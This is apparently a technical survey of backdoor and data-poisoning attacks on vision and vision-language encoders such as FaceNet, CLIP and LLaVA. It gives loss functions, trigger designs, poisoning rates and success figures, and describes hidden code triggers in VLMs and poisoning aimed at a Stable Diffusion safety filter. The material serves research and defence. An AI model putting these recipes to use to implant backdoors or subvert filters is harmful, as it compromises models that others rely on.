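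The backdoor reduces recognition accuracy more for people who resemble Chris. If someone's embeddings have a cosine of 0.3 with Chris's average, the squared distances between that person's photos grow by about 10%, which would still leave most of them within the threshold.

### Merging two people

To make Alice and Bob match, the attacker projects every embedding along the difference between their average directions. Embeddings of different people are usually close to 90 degrees apart, so Alice might be at (1, 0, 0) and Bob at (0, 1, 0), which makes the difference (1, −1, 0). The projection replaces the first two coordinates of every embedding with their average, so both embeddings become (0.5, 0.5, 0).

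The merged group is wider than either person's photos were before. Two photos of Alice at (0.98, 0, 0.17) and (0.98, 0, −0.17) start 20 degrees apart. Projection moves them to (0.49, 0.49, 0.17) and (0.49, 0.49, −0.17), which are 28 degrees apart. After rescaling to unit length, their squared distance is 0.23, up from 0.12. Alice lies 45 degrees north of the removed direction's equator and Bob lies 45 degrees south. Since cos²45° is 1/2, the latitude formula implies that squared distances within the group double, which can push some pairs over the threshold.

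Zehavi and colleagues correct this by stretching the space by a factor of about √2 along the direction of the merged group. In the example, (0.49, 0.49) becomes (0.70, 0.70), and Alice's two photos are 20 degrees apart again. A larger stretch would tighten the group further but would also distort other people's embeddings more.

Projection and stretching are both linear, so the attacker can multiply them into the last weight matrix. The edited network has the same layers and the same number of weights as the original.

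A person hidden in this way could pass a camera that searches for wanted people, and investigators could not link sightings of that person from different streets. If the backdoor merges two people, one could use the other's passport. Asking travellers to take off glasses and stickers defeats many triggers but would not help here.

### Results on FaceNet

Zehavi and colleagues tested the edits on a popular open version of FaceNet with 512-number embeddings. They computed the directions from 90% of each person's photos, measured success on the rest, and averaged the results over 100 attacks. Each edit's first table row uses the standard LFW pairs. SLLFW replaces LFW's non-matching pairs with pairs of people who look alike.

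| Edit, randomly chosen people | Test list | Attack success | Accuracy on others, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide one person | LFW | 97.4% | 99.35% | 99.32% |
| Hide one person | SLLFW | 99.5% | 94.85% | 94.69% |
| Merge two people | LFW | 94.8% | 99.35% | 99.30% |
| Merge two people | SLLFW | 77.5% | 94.85% | 94.66% |

Hiding a person succeeds when two photos of that person fail to match, and merging two people succeeds when a photo of one matches a photo of the other. In separate attacks to hide ten celebrities, 97.0–98.3% of same-person photo pairs failed to match. After Morgan Freeman was merged with Scarlett Johansson, 98.5% of photo pairs showing one of each matched. The rate was at least 98.1% for three other merges of very different-looking people.

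Accuracy on other people fell by less than 0.05 percentage points in just over half of the single-backdoor tests, and never by more than 0.19 points. On LFW, 0.05 points is three pairs, so these figures are weak evidence about performance at strict thresholds, although the geometry suggests that the changes would be small there too.

The threshold matters more for the attack itself. Zehavi and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on each test list. Lists with lookalikes required a stricter threshold, and success at merging fell from 94.8% to 77.5%, or to 67.5% for an encoder trained on a different face collection, while success at hiding rose. A border system with a very strict threshold would therefore probably be more vulnerable to people trying to avoid recognition than to impostors.

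Several attackers can edit the same encoder without knowing about each other. With all ten celebrities hidden in one model, each attack still worked at least 96.4% of the time, and accuracy on other people was 98.87%.

The edit leaves a trace in the weights. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take, and ordinary training almost always gives the last matrix full rank. Each projection removes one direction and lowers the rank by one, which anyone with the file can check. Zehavi and colleagues also describe a variant that avoids this check.

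### BadEncoder

BadEncoder, an attack by Jia and colleagues, ties the backdoor to a trigger that the attacker can add to any picture, such as a white square in the corner, rather than to particular people, as a projection does. The attacker chooses a class that a future classifier might use, such as trucks, and downloads a photo of a truck as a reference. The attacker then fine-tunes the encoder so that every picture with the trigger gets an embedding close to the reference's. A classifier that recognises the reference as a truck will probably label those pictures as trucks too.

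Let f be the clean encoder, f′ the altered one, r the reference, x an ordinary image and x* the same image with the trigger. The loss is L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, with

L₀ = −cos(f′(x*), f′(r)),

L₁ = −cos(f′(r), f(r)),

L₂ = −cos(f′(x), f(x)),

averaged over a set of unlabelled images. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1 by default. L₀ pulls triggered images towards the reference. L₁ keeps the reference where the clean encoder put it, and L₂ does the same for ordinary images.

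Jia and colleagues removed each term in turn from an attack on a small encoder. They measured the accuracy of a ten-class classifier trained on the encoder's embeddings and the share of triggered test images it assigned to the target class.

| Loss | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 76.1% | 10.4% |
| All three terms | 76.2% | 99.7% |
| Without L₀ | 76.5% | 9.5% |
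| Without L₁ | 75.9% | 59.2% |
| Without L₂ | 50.1% | 9.1% |

Removing L₂ ruins the attack as well as the accuracy. The damaged classifier no longer recognises the reference, so landing near it achieves nothing.

The attack also worked on encoders that companies had released. With Google's ImageNet encoder, it succeeded at least 98.9% of the time on each of three tasks. When Jia and colleagues trained a classifier on CLIP's embeddings, the attack succeeded at least 99.3% of the time, and accuracy fell by at most 0.4 percentage points. OpenAI had trained CLIP on 400 million image–text pairs, but inserting the backdoor took only 50,000 small, unrelated images.

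Zero-shot classification gave similar rates, between 99.8% and 100%. The 100% comes from a test on house numbers and is weak evidence of the backdoor's effect, because clean CLIP classified only 11.7% of those digits correctly and already assigned 53.6% of the triggered images to the target digit.

These numbers also depend on the attacker having picked a good reference. Of three truck photos from the web, one gave a success rate of 99.7%, while the others gave 11.6% and 0.2% because the classifier didn't recognise them as trucks. An attacker who can't see the classifier can't check this in advance. Using all three photos together raised the success rate to 99.2%, so an attacker can guard against a bad choice with little extra effort by using a handful of references.

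One encoder can carry several backdoors. Jia and colleagues planted three triggers for three different tasks at once, with attack success rates of 93.4%, 100% and 100%. But the attacker must guess which classes later products will use.

### Triggered images that blend in

BadEncoder maps all triggered images to nearly the same embedding. *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on one altered encoder, the average cosine similarity was 0.99 between two triggered images and 0.27 between two clean ones. The triggered embeddings also lay outside the region that clean images occupy. A verification system built on such an encoder would match almost any two triggered inputs, but the tight cluster also makes the backdoor detectable.

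The DRUPE attack spreads out the triggered embeddings. It makes 50 cropped and recoloured copies of each reference photo and pulls each triggered image only towards the nearest copy, while pushing triggered images away from each other. Another loss term compares the triggered and clean embeddings along many random directions and reduces the difference between the two groups. Squeezing the clean embeddings together would also reduce this difference but would damage the encoder, so the loss penalises a change in their spread.

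The table gives averages over nine combinations of encoder and task.

| | BadEncoder | DRUPE |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy on clean images | 81.3% | 80.5% |
| Attack success | 99.0% | 97.7% |
| Cosine between two triggered images | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| Cosine between two clean images | 0.33 | 0.31 |

DRUPE's disguise lowers attack success only slightly on these encoders. The drop is larger on CLIP, where zero-shot attack success was 91.4%, compared with 99.5% for BadEncoder. In one test, a detector that searches for tight clusters flagged all ten BadEncoder models and none of the ten DRUPE models. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a suspect encoder's embeddings with those of trusted encoders.

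The backdoor partly survives even if the customer retrains the whole network on their task instead of only the classifier. When Tao and colleagues did this, DRUPE's success rate fell from 96.7% to 48.6%. They argue that few customers will retrain large encoders this way because of the cost.

Other successors hide the trigger in the picture. Faint colour shifts and similar triggers work on ordinary classifiers but work poorly on encoders trained without labels. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self supervised Learning* (2025) attributes this to an overlap between triggered images and the distorted copies used in training. An encoder that has learned to treat a recoloured picture as the same picture will tend to ignore a trigger that looks like recolouring. The paper's attack therefore optimises a trigger that is hard to see but differs from those distortions. *DSBA* (2026) generates a different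 trigger for each image. It assumes that the attacker runs the encoder's original training, and it threatens only customers who take an encoder from an untrusted source.

### Vision-language models that inherit the backdoor

A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, usually consists of a vision encoder, a language model and a small connector that translates the encoder's output for the language model. Two widely used open models, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, use existing vision encoders that were kept frozen throughout training. A backdoor in the encoder would therefore pass unchanged into the finished model.

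Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, built such an attack, called BadVision. Fooling a vision-language model is harder than fooling a classifier. To fool a classifier, an attacker only has to move an embedding across a boundary, and the classifier often uses only about 512 numbers. A vision-language model uses the encoder's internal values, which can number more than 40,000, to describe colours, objects and background. Two attacks that only add training data raised the average cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings and that of a chosen picture by only about 0.03 at most.

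BadVision first optimises its trigger instead of choosing an arbitrary one. With the clean encoder frozen, it finds a faint pattern that changes each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels and moves most images' embeddings part of the way towards the target picture's. The encoder then needs only small changes to move them the rest of the way. Fine-tuning uses terms like BadEncoder's L₀ and L₂, plus one that keeps the encoder's response to other faint patterns normal, so that a detector searching for a trigger is less likely to find one.

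The target was a picture of a cat lying on a carpet. Liu and Zhang counted a triggered image as a success if the model's caption for it mentioned the target's main content. The table gives the results on photos from COCO, a standard image collection. Its middle columns show the average cosine similarity between triggered images and the target, and between each clean image's embeddings before and after the attack.

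| Attack | Triggered image and target, CLIP | Clean image before and after, CLIP | Success, LLaVA with CLIP | Success, MiniGPT-4 with EVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern, clean encoder | 0.55 | unchanged | 21% | 3% |
| BadEncoder | 0.59 | 0.55 | 2% | 99% |
| BadVision | 0.85 | 0.95 | 100% | 99% |

BadEncoder failed on CLIP, although Jia and colleagues had reported success rates above 99% in tests where classifiers only had to output the right category. In Liu and Zhang's test, the fine-tuning also badly damaged CLIP's embeddings of clean images, and LLaVA's ordinary performance collapsed. They suspect that CLIP lacks the capacity to learn BadEncoder's backdoor while keeping its normal behaviour. EVA, the larger encoder in MiniGPT-4, could do both.

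BadVision lowered LLaVA's scores on ordinary images by an average of 1.4 points across eight benchmarks. On triggered images, the average relative error was 77.6%. LLaVA still answered nearly 35% of questions about triggered images correctly, but more than a third of the questions were yes-or-no, and it got 54% of those right, little better than guessing. It answered 14.7% of the open-ended questions correctly.

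The backdoor also worked, without further training, in a version of LLaVA with 13 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. Attacks that alter the language model have to be repeated for each size. The same encoder could also affect image search, since *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) notes that retrieval systems typically use a frozen CLIP too. However, Liu and Zhang added their trigger to image files, and a pattern this faint might not survive being printed and photographed.

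Weights are not the only part of a download that an attacker can change. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, hide the backdoor in the code that defines the network. The added code checks whether the input text contains a secret token, which might be a character that looks like an ordinary letter. If it does, the code adds a fixed vector s to the values inside one layer:

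h becomes h + s·T, where T is 1 if the token is present and 0 otherwise.

The attacker computes s by averaging the layer's values over prompts that express the desired behaviour, subtracting the average over harmless prompts, and scaling the result. This requires no training. Without the token, the network computes exactly what it did before, so no accuracy test on ordinary inputs would find a difference. Briglia and colleagues demonstrate the attack on CLIP, LLaVA and several other models, where it can alter answers, insert harmful content into generated images or change search rankings. Checking the weights alone would miss the added logic, so they propose auditing the code as well.

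Recent attacks also target the parts around the encoder. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) puts the backdoor in the connector, and the attacker can activate it through a different type of input from the one used to plant it. *Under the Skin* (October 2026) starts with a language model that already has a backdoor triggered by text. Because images and text enter the language model in a shared space, an attacker can work backwards through a clean, frozen vision encoder to find an image whose embedding acts like the text trigger. A developer who verifies the encoder can therefore still end up with a model that responds to a trigger in an image.

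## Poisoning unlabelled images

SimCLR, MoCo and similar methods treat two crops of one image as a positive pair, so an attacker can influence training by choosing what appears together in an image, even though there is no label or caption to falsify.

In nearly all the attacks below, the attacker can only add or alter pre-training images. Somebody else trains the encoder, and a downstream classifier then learns from clean, correctly labelled images.

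### A patch on half of one class

In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) poisoned ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet categories with about 1,300 images each. They chose a target category, such as Rottweilers, and pasted a coloured square 50 pixels wide at a random place on half of its images. This poisoned about 650 images, or 0.5% of the set.

After training an encoder on this data, they froze it and trained a linear classifier on 1% of the labels. They then pasted the square on all 5,000 test images and counted false positives, meaning images from the other 99 categories that the classifier assigned to the target. The table gives averages over ten combinations of target and square.

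| Training method | False positives, clean encoder | False positives, poisoned encoder | Share of the 4,950 possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 | 29% |
| MSF | 13 | 830 | 17% |
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 | 9% |
| MAE | 13 | 82 | 2% |
| RotNet | 49 | 63 | 1% |
| Jigsaw | 47 | 58 | 1% |

BYOL, MSF and MoCo v2 pull different views of an image together. The other methods learn from a single view: RotNet predicts how far an image has been rotated, Jigsaw puts shuffled tiles in order, and MAE fills in hidden parts. Saha and colleagues suspect that this difference explains the results. However, the Jigsaw and RotNet encoders were only about 20% accurate on clean images, and might not have learned to link a patch with a dog breed in any case. MAE was accurate, but testing it involved retraining the whole network on clean labels, which could have weakened the backdoor.

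The number of false positives varied widely between targets. With MoCo v2, the patch produced 96 for pickup trucks and 1,480 for tabby cats. With BYOL, the number ranged from 289 for vacuum cleaners to 3,682 for gas masks. Giving the downstream classifier more clean labels did not help. When Saha and colleagues used 10% of the labels instead of 1%, the average number of false positives rose to 606 for MoCo v2 and 1,872 for BYOL.

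The attack weakened as the poison rate fell. With MoCo v2, patching every image of the target class (a rate of 1%) gave 1,683 false positives. At 0.05%, or about 65 images, the count was almost the same as for a clean encoder.

On the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, patching every Rottweiler photo poisoned only 0.1% of the images. False positives rose from 52 to 1,013, about 2% of the test images, even though the attack used twice as many poisoned photos as the 0.5% attack on ImageNet-100. The proportion of poisoned images therefore seems to matter as well as their number. But this count understates the effect, because many patched images were classified as similar dogs, such as Dobermans. An attacker can use this to target a broader concept. When Saha and colleagues added the patch to photos of ten kinds of cat, five of the ten most common wrong answers were cats.

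### Is the patch context, or a partner for the object?

One possible explanation is that one crop sometimes contains the patch while the other contains the dog, so training pulls their embeddings together. Saha and colleagues tested this by changing MoCo v2's pairs so that, for each poisoned image, one view came from the patched version and the other from the original. False positives fell from 461 to 52.

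They concluded that the attack depends on both views containing the patch. The patch looks nearly the same in each view, so the encoder can easily use it to match them and learns to detect it. Because the patch appears only in pictures of the target class, the encoder treats it as part of that class's usual context. In another test, they patched 5% of all images, chosen at random across categories. Accuracy on patched test images fell by only about five percentage points, which fits the idea that the encoder doesn't strongly associate a patch with anything when its context is inconsistent.

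However, a more effective attack relies on the separation that this control seems to rule out. *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced CorruptEncoder, which cuts objects of the target class out of a few photos and pastes them onto unrelated backgrounds. It places the patch well away from the object, so that one crop can show the object and the other the patch. Using three reference objects and 650 poisoned images, CorruptEncoder made the classifier assign 96.2% of patched test images to the target class, compared with 5.5% for the attack by Saha and colleagues in the same test.

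The two findings are compatible because the crops that contain the patch differ. In the control, both views usually showed the target object, a dog. The encoder could match them by the dog alone, and since only one view had the patch, ignoring the patch lowered the loss. In a CorruptEncoder image, the crop with the patch contains no dog. Backgrounds vary from image to image, so the patch is the only thing these crops share, and the encoder can best match them to the dog by giving the patch an embedding similar to the dog's.

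The control therefore shows that adding a patch to one view of a dog is not enough. It provides little evidence about pairing a patch alone with a dog. Cropping probably produced a few such pairs in the control, but ImageNet objects often fill much of the frame, so pairs with the dog in both views would have outnumbered them.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their explanation more directly by changing the cropping. Without random cropping, attack success fell to 2%, the same as for a clean encoder. They then kept random cropping but took the second crop from a region only slightly larger than the first, so that the two views usually showed the same things. Attack success was 0.9% when the region was 20% larger, but returned to 84.1% when it was 50% larger. The 20% limit defended against the attack but lowered accuracy on clean images from 61.2% to 56.3%.

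### How often two crops separate

A one-dimensional picture shows how the layout affects the odds. Suppose the picture is a line of length 1, with the object filling the left half and the trigger somewhere in the right half. Each crop has length 0.3, so its left end can be anywhere from 0 to 0.7. The crop lies wholly in the left half if it starts between 0 and 0.2, and wholly in the right half if it starts between 0.5 and 0.7. Each has a probability of 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. The chance that the two views fall in opposite halves is

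2 × (0.2/0.7)² ≈ 0.16.

About one pair in six is therefore useful to the attacker, provided that the crop from the right half includes the whole trigger. Every such crop includes a trigger of width 0.1 in the middle of that half, from 0.7 to 0.8, but almost none include one at the far end, from 0.9 to 1.

The size of the background also affects the useful share. With an object of length 0.5 and the trigger in the middle of the remaining space, the share drops to 11% if the whole picture has a length of 0.9, because there is less room for a crop that contains the trigger but not the object. At a length of 1.2 it drops to 10%, because more crops miss both. For this crop length, the best picture is exactly twice as long as the object.

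Zhang and colleagues analysed the same problem in two dimensions. For a picture of width W and height H, an object of width w and height h, and a square crop of side s, the probability that the crop lies inside the object is

p = (w − s)(h − s) / ((W − s)(H − s)).

They derived a similar expression for crops that contain the trigger but none of the object, then averaged the product over crop sizes. Their best layout puts the object at the edge of the picture and the trigger in the centre of the remaining area. The picture is as tall as the object and about twice as wide, or as wide as the object and about twice as tall. In their experiments, attack success also peaked at a ratio of two.

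The one-dimensional example works so well because of the picture's height. If the picture is only as tall as the object, the crop can't extend above or below the object, and the formula again gives 29%. If the picture were twice as tall, the chance of separating the object from the trigger would fall from 16% to 1.3%.

Real training uses crops of many sizes. If every crop size up to the picture's height is equally likely, and the trigger is one-fifth as wide as the object, the chance that one view contains the object and the other the trigger averages about 4.5% in the best layout. Zhang and colleagues trained for 200 passes through the data, so at that rate 650 poisoned images would produce about 5,800 such pairs.

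CorruptEncoder can still fail if the downstream classifier doesn't recognise the reference object, as happened with some of BadEncoder's reference photos. On a task with pet breeds, CorruptEncoder's success rate was 72.1%. Zhang and colleagues raised it to 93.6% by making some of the poisoned images combine reference photos with other photos of the same breed, which pulled the references closer to the rest of their class.

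### Joining whole pictures

*PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) describes an attack that needs no trigger and aims to make a classifier mislabel one chosen, unaltered photo. The attacker places that photo beside or above a photo from the target class and adds the joined picture to the training data. When the two crops used in training fall in different halves, training pulls the chosen photo's embedding towards the target class. Similar joined pictures already occur on the web, so the format alone would not reveal the poison.

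Liu and colleagues assumed the attacker has 50 photos from the target class and controls 1% of the training images. They pre-trained encoders on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny pictures, and attacked classifiers for three other tasks. The chosen photo got the wrong label in eight of ten trials on everyday objects, nine of ten on face masks, and five of ten on satellite images. In the everyday-object trials, its average cosine similarity to the target-class photos rose from 0.18 to 0.69.

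Each result comes from only ten trials, so small differences mean little. In a separate test with nine trials per target class, the attack succeeded only once when the target was "dog". The classifier recognised just 49.5% of ordinary dogs, so moving a photo close to dog photos often didn't get it labelled "dog".

*Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent attack, Noisy Alignment, that again uses a trigger. The attacker puts the trigger on a photo of something else, such as a panda, and places this beside a photo from the target class. CorruptEncoder trains the encoder to embed the trigger near the target class, but the panda in a patched photo still affects the embedding. Noisy Alignment also trains the encoder to ignore the panda whenever the trigger is present.

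Chen and colleagues explain this by splitting the embedding of a patched image into two parts. Let u be the embedding of a target-class photo, scaled to length 1. The patched image's embedding has a component of size a along u and a remainder of size r at right angles to it, so

cos θ = a / √(a² + r²),

where θ is the angle between the two embeddings. The attack can improve the match by increasing a or by shrinking r, which carries most of the information about the panda. If the cosine starts at 0.5, halving r while leaving a unchanged raises it to 0.76.

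With 650 joined pictures in ImageNet-100, attack success was 97.1% for SimSiam, 84.8% for MoCo v2, 71.4% for BYOL and 64.8% for SimCLR. An attacker who could insert the same pairs directly into training would reach 96–99%, so relying on random crops weakens the attack. The attack also requires many more target-class photos than CorruptEncoder, which used three. Chen and colleagues used as many as there were poisoned images.

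On CIFAR-10, the attack had success rates of 73–86%. The reported poison rate was 0.5%, but the 2,500 poisoned images would be 5% of the 50,000 in the training set.

### Triggers that no crop can remove

A trigger that covers the whole image appears in every crop, so cropping cannot separate it from the object. CTRL, the attack in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022), uses such a trigger. It converts an image of the target class into a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies, strengthens one frequency, and converts the result back. This adds a faint repeating pattern across the whole image. The attacker can keep the pattern weak in the poisoned images to avoid notice, and make it stronger when using the backdoor.

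CTRL supports the idea that an encoder can learn a trigger as context. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, describe the mechanism with a simplified formula. Suppose the embedding of a poisoned truck is a mixture

(1 − α)·x + α·t,

where x represents the truck, t the trigger, and α the trigger's share. Comparing two crops then produces four products: truck with truck, trigger with trigger, and truck with trigger in both orders. If α is 0.3, their weights are 0.49, 0.09, 0.21 and 0.21. The encoder can therefore make the crops more similar by moving the trigger's embedding towards the truck's, even though both crops contain both features. Real encoders don't mix features this neatly, but the formula shows why a trigger can acquire a class's meaning without ever appearing apart from it.

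CTRL's success depends heavily on the training method. Dai and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and found success rates of 97.9% for SimCLR, 93.2% for SimSiam, about 66% for BYOL and about 10% for MoCo v2, which is chance level with ten classes.

Blurring can also destroy the pattern. In a test on ImageNet-100 by Sun and colleagues, adding blurred views to the encoder's training cut CTRL's success rate from 35.6% to 1.0%. The attack may also work better on small images. According to *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025), the original experiments reduced ImageNet-100 images to 64 by 64 pixels.

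Sun and colleagues designed a trigger to survive such changes. Their attacker trains a small network, the generator, to add a faint pattern to any image, changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. The attacker alternates between two levels of optimisation. The inner level trains a substitute encoder on poisoned data, with the usual crops and colour changes. The outer level adjusts the generator so that the substitute places altered images close to the target class. The resulting pattern still works after an encoder has trained on it.

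The attacker needs unlabelled photos of the target class but doesn't need to know the victim's training method. When the attacker used SimSiam as the substitute and a poison rate of 1%, the attack's success rate on ImageNet-100 was 96.5% against SimCLR, 99.8% against BYOL and 98.6% against SimSiam. Blurring made no difference. When the target class was nautilus, the pattern contained tentacle-like shapes. Because the pattern varied with the image, training was less likely to push the poisoned images apart.

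This attack may not really be a backdoor, because Chen and colleagues report that the trigger fooled classifiers 80–90% of the time on CIFAR-10 even when the encoder was clean. If so, an attacker could use the trigger without poisoning any data, and poisoning would add little. After adjusting for the clean encoder's rate, Chen and colleagues put the attack's success at only 9–18% on CIFAR-10 and 23–47% on ImageNet-100. Sun and colleagues report a rate of about 10% for clean encoders on CIFAR-10, so the two studies disagree unless Sun and colleagues used a different trigger for that baseline.

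### The same attacks in other hands

Several of these studies also tested earlier attacks, and their results differ so much that published success rates are a poor guide to which attack is strongest. The table gives success rates on ImageNet-100. Ranges cover different training methods, and Zhang and colleagues' figures are for MoCo v2 only.

| Attack | Zhang and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Dai and colleagues |
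|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on one class | 5.5% | 6–14% | 34–70% | near chance |
| CTRL | 29% | 36–47% | 0–5% | near chance |
| CorruptEncoder | 96% | not tested | 20–55% | not tested |
| Bi-level trigger | not tested | 96–100% | 32–78% | about 80% |
| Noisy Alignment | not tested | not tested | 65–97% | 85% to nearly 100% |

The paper that introduces an attack usually reports its best results. CorruptEncoder reached 96% in its original test but at most 55% in a test by Chen and colleagues, even though they used the improved version. The simple patch did much better in their test than in the original one. Differences in blurring, poison rates and the downstream classifier probably account for some of these gaps.

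Dai and colleagues tested six attacks designed by others, which makes theirs the most neutral comparison. Only Noisy Alignment and the bi-level trigger worked consistently on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100. CorruptEncoder and PoisonedEncoder did no better than chance on CIFAR-10, so Dai and colleagues left them out of the ImageNet-100 test.

They attribute both failures to the target class being present in the pre-training data, where its many clean images interfere with the backdoor. That explanation fits poorly with CorruptEncoder's original 96.2%, because its target was a dog breed also present in the pre-training set. The small size of CIFAR-10 images might be a better explanation. PoisonedEncoder's failure is less surprising, since its designers meant it to move particular photos, not every image with a trigger.

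Dai and colleagues also found that images with the trigger had similar embeddings regardless of their content, even when few of them were classified as the target class. An attack with a low success rate in classification may therefore still have damaged the embeddings. Two inputs with the trigger could still match each other, as in the master-face attacks with shuffled labels.

### Attacking the groups themselves

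Contrastive clustering sorts images into groups without labels. To the usual contrastive loss, it adds a second loss that encourages two crops of an image to land in the same group. Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, argue that the second loss strengthens a backdoor, because the usual loss first gives images with the same trigger similar embeddings and the second then assigns them to the same group.

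The main experiment used a different trigger for each class and added it to some of that class's training images. At test time, each image was given another class's trigger. With 10% of the training data poisoned, accuracy on ImageNet-10, a set of ten categories, was 88.4% on clean images and 73.3% on triggered ones. On STL-10, which also has ten categories, the figures were 76.5% and 10.4%. The triggers lowered the accuracy of a model trained on clean data by at most half a percentage point.

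Some of the original grouping survived on STL-10, although the accuracy looks like the result of random grouping. Clustering accuracy normally uses the best one-to-one match between groups and true classes, which can't give less than 10% with ten classes. Zhou and colleagues report values as low as 8.4% at other poison rates, so they probably kept the matching from the clean images. Under that rule, a trigger that moved every truck into the cat group would give zero accuracy for trucks, even though the trucks stayed together. A measure of shared information between groups and classes, which doesn't depend on how the groups are matched, fell only from 68.5 to 43.6 out of 100.

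This attacker also needs far more access than the one with 650 patched photos. The poisoning rate of 10% is twenty times as high, and the attacker must know each image's class to assign a different trigger to each class. When Zhou and colleagues poisoned only one class of ImageNet-10, accuracy was 80.5% on triggered images and 89.3% on clean ones.

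## Poisoning image–caption pairs

A false caption acts like a false label, but CLIP can fit it by changing either of its two encoders. If someone pairs a cat photo with a caption about basketball, training can move the photo's embedding towards those of basketball captions, or move the caption's embedding towards those of cat photos and leave the photo's embedding unchanged.

Carlini and Terzis wanted training to move the photo's embedding, so they paired the photo with many different captions. Moving one photo's embedding is easier than moving every caption's. For the target category "basketball", they searched the training data for captions containing that word. In another version, they used the 80 standard phrases that CLIP's zero-shot classifier builds from a category name, such as "a photo of a basketball". Later defence papers, including *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023), test against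 captions chosen in the same two ways.

If the photo appears with 100 different captions, each pass through the data pulls the photo's embedding 100 times in roughly the same direction, but pulls each caption's embedding only once. Correct pairs also hold the captions' embeddings in place. A caption copied from the training data still appears with its own photo, and many other captions use "basketball" correctly. The attacked photo may have no correct caption in the data.

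*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives a slightly different reason for varying the captions. It argues that varied captions make the poison change the image encoder itself, not just the projection layers that map each encoder's output into the shared space.

Three such pairs among 3 million worked 40% of the time. When Carlini and Terzis poisoned a set of 15 million captioned photos, 15 false pairs worked 20% of the time. They describe the larger set as not much harder to poison, though the attack worked half as often at the same poison rate. The two sets have different kinds of captions, which could account for some of the difference.

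The backdoor attack added a checkerboard patch 16 pixels wide to many different photos, each 224 pixels wide, and gave each photo a caption from the target category. The poisoned pairs share only the patch and the topic of their captions, so the model learns to associate the two. With 300 poisoned pairs in 3 million (0.01%), the patch caused zero-shot classifiers to misclassify images 50% of the time.

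### Measuring a backdoor by similarity

Whether a backdoor takes hold varies from one training run to the next, so a reliable success rate requires many models. Carlini and Terzis trained 32 for each of three poison rates, which took about 10,000 hours of GPU time. For further tests they introduced a cheaper measure, the backdoor z-score:

z = (S* − S) / σ.

At a poison rate of 0.01%, the average cosine similarity between two different images that both carry the trigger was 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for two ordinary images. The reported gap is five standard deviations of the similarities between ordinary images.

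The paper's formula divides by the variance, σ², which is probably a slip. If a gap of 0.68 equals five standard deviations, σ is about 0.14. Dividing by the variance would then give a score of about 37, but the paper's scores are around 5.

Carlini and Terzis justify the z-score by showing that the more similar two images' embeddings are, the more likely a classifier is to give them the same label. They then treat the z-score as a direct measure of attack success, which is too strong because triggered images can lie close to each other without lying near the target category. The z-score is more directly relevant to verification, where two triggered inputs with a cosine similarity of 0.78 would easily pass a threshold of 0.35.

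### Three hundred poisons in a growing dataset

Carlini and Terzis used this z-score to test the effect of scale, with eight models for each setting. They kept the number of poisoned pairs at 300 and varied the training set from 50,000 to 3 million pairs. The score stayed almost constant, although the poison rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With only 75 poisoned pairs, the score stayed steady up to a million training pairs and dropped at two and three million.

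The number of poisoned pairs therefore seems to matter more than their share of the training data, as long as there are enough of them. This fits the earlier calculation, in which clean pairs without the trigger do not directly counteract it.

Le Roux and colleagues' face backdoors stopped working when batches of 1,024 photos contained 0.1 poisoned photos on average. Carlini and Terzis also used batches of 1,024, and their 300 poisoned pairs in 3 million give the same average, but their backdoor still worked half the time. This fits less well with Le Roux and colleagues' explanation. Backdoors may need about one poisoned example per batch when a model is fine-tuned with a face-recognition loss, but that is not a general rule.

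The best way to place the patch also depends on the number of poisoned pairs. With 75 pairs, a patch always in the same corner gave a z-score of 2.5, while randomly placed patches gave almost zero. Above about 300 pairs, random placement worked much better, and the trigger worked anywhere in the image. In a separate test with 75 pairs, a patch 2 pixels wide was too small to plant a backdoor, but one 4 pixels wide was enough.

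Larger models were easier to backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the trigger. With 5 million parameters, the z-score was sometimes 0.3 and sometimes 5.4, and with 30 million it was always between 5.1 and 5.9.

These models are too small to show how vulnerable today's encoders are, and three model sizes are too few to extrapolate from. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on 400 million pairs, and LAION-2B-en, a later public dataset, has 2.3 billion. The small models were also trained on every poisoned pair 30 times. An encoder trained on billions of pairs in only a few passes would use each one far less often, so an attacker might need many more poisoned pairs to corrupt it.

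In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested poisoning at a more realistic scale by training one CLIP model on LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million web images with their captions. For each of ten categories, such as "apple", they found 1,000 captions that already contained the category name and replaced their images with copies of one unrelated photo. The trained model put six of the ten photos in the intended category.

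Carlini and colleagues also attacked a content filter through the same model. The safety filter in the image generator Stable Diffusion compares an image's CLIP embedding with a list of forbidden concepts and applies a cosine threshold. They took ten harmless photos and used each to replace 1,000 images that LAION had marked as unsafe. The filter then flagged nine of the ten photos.

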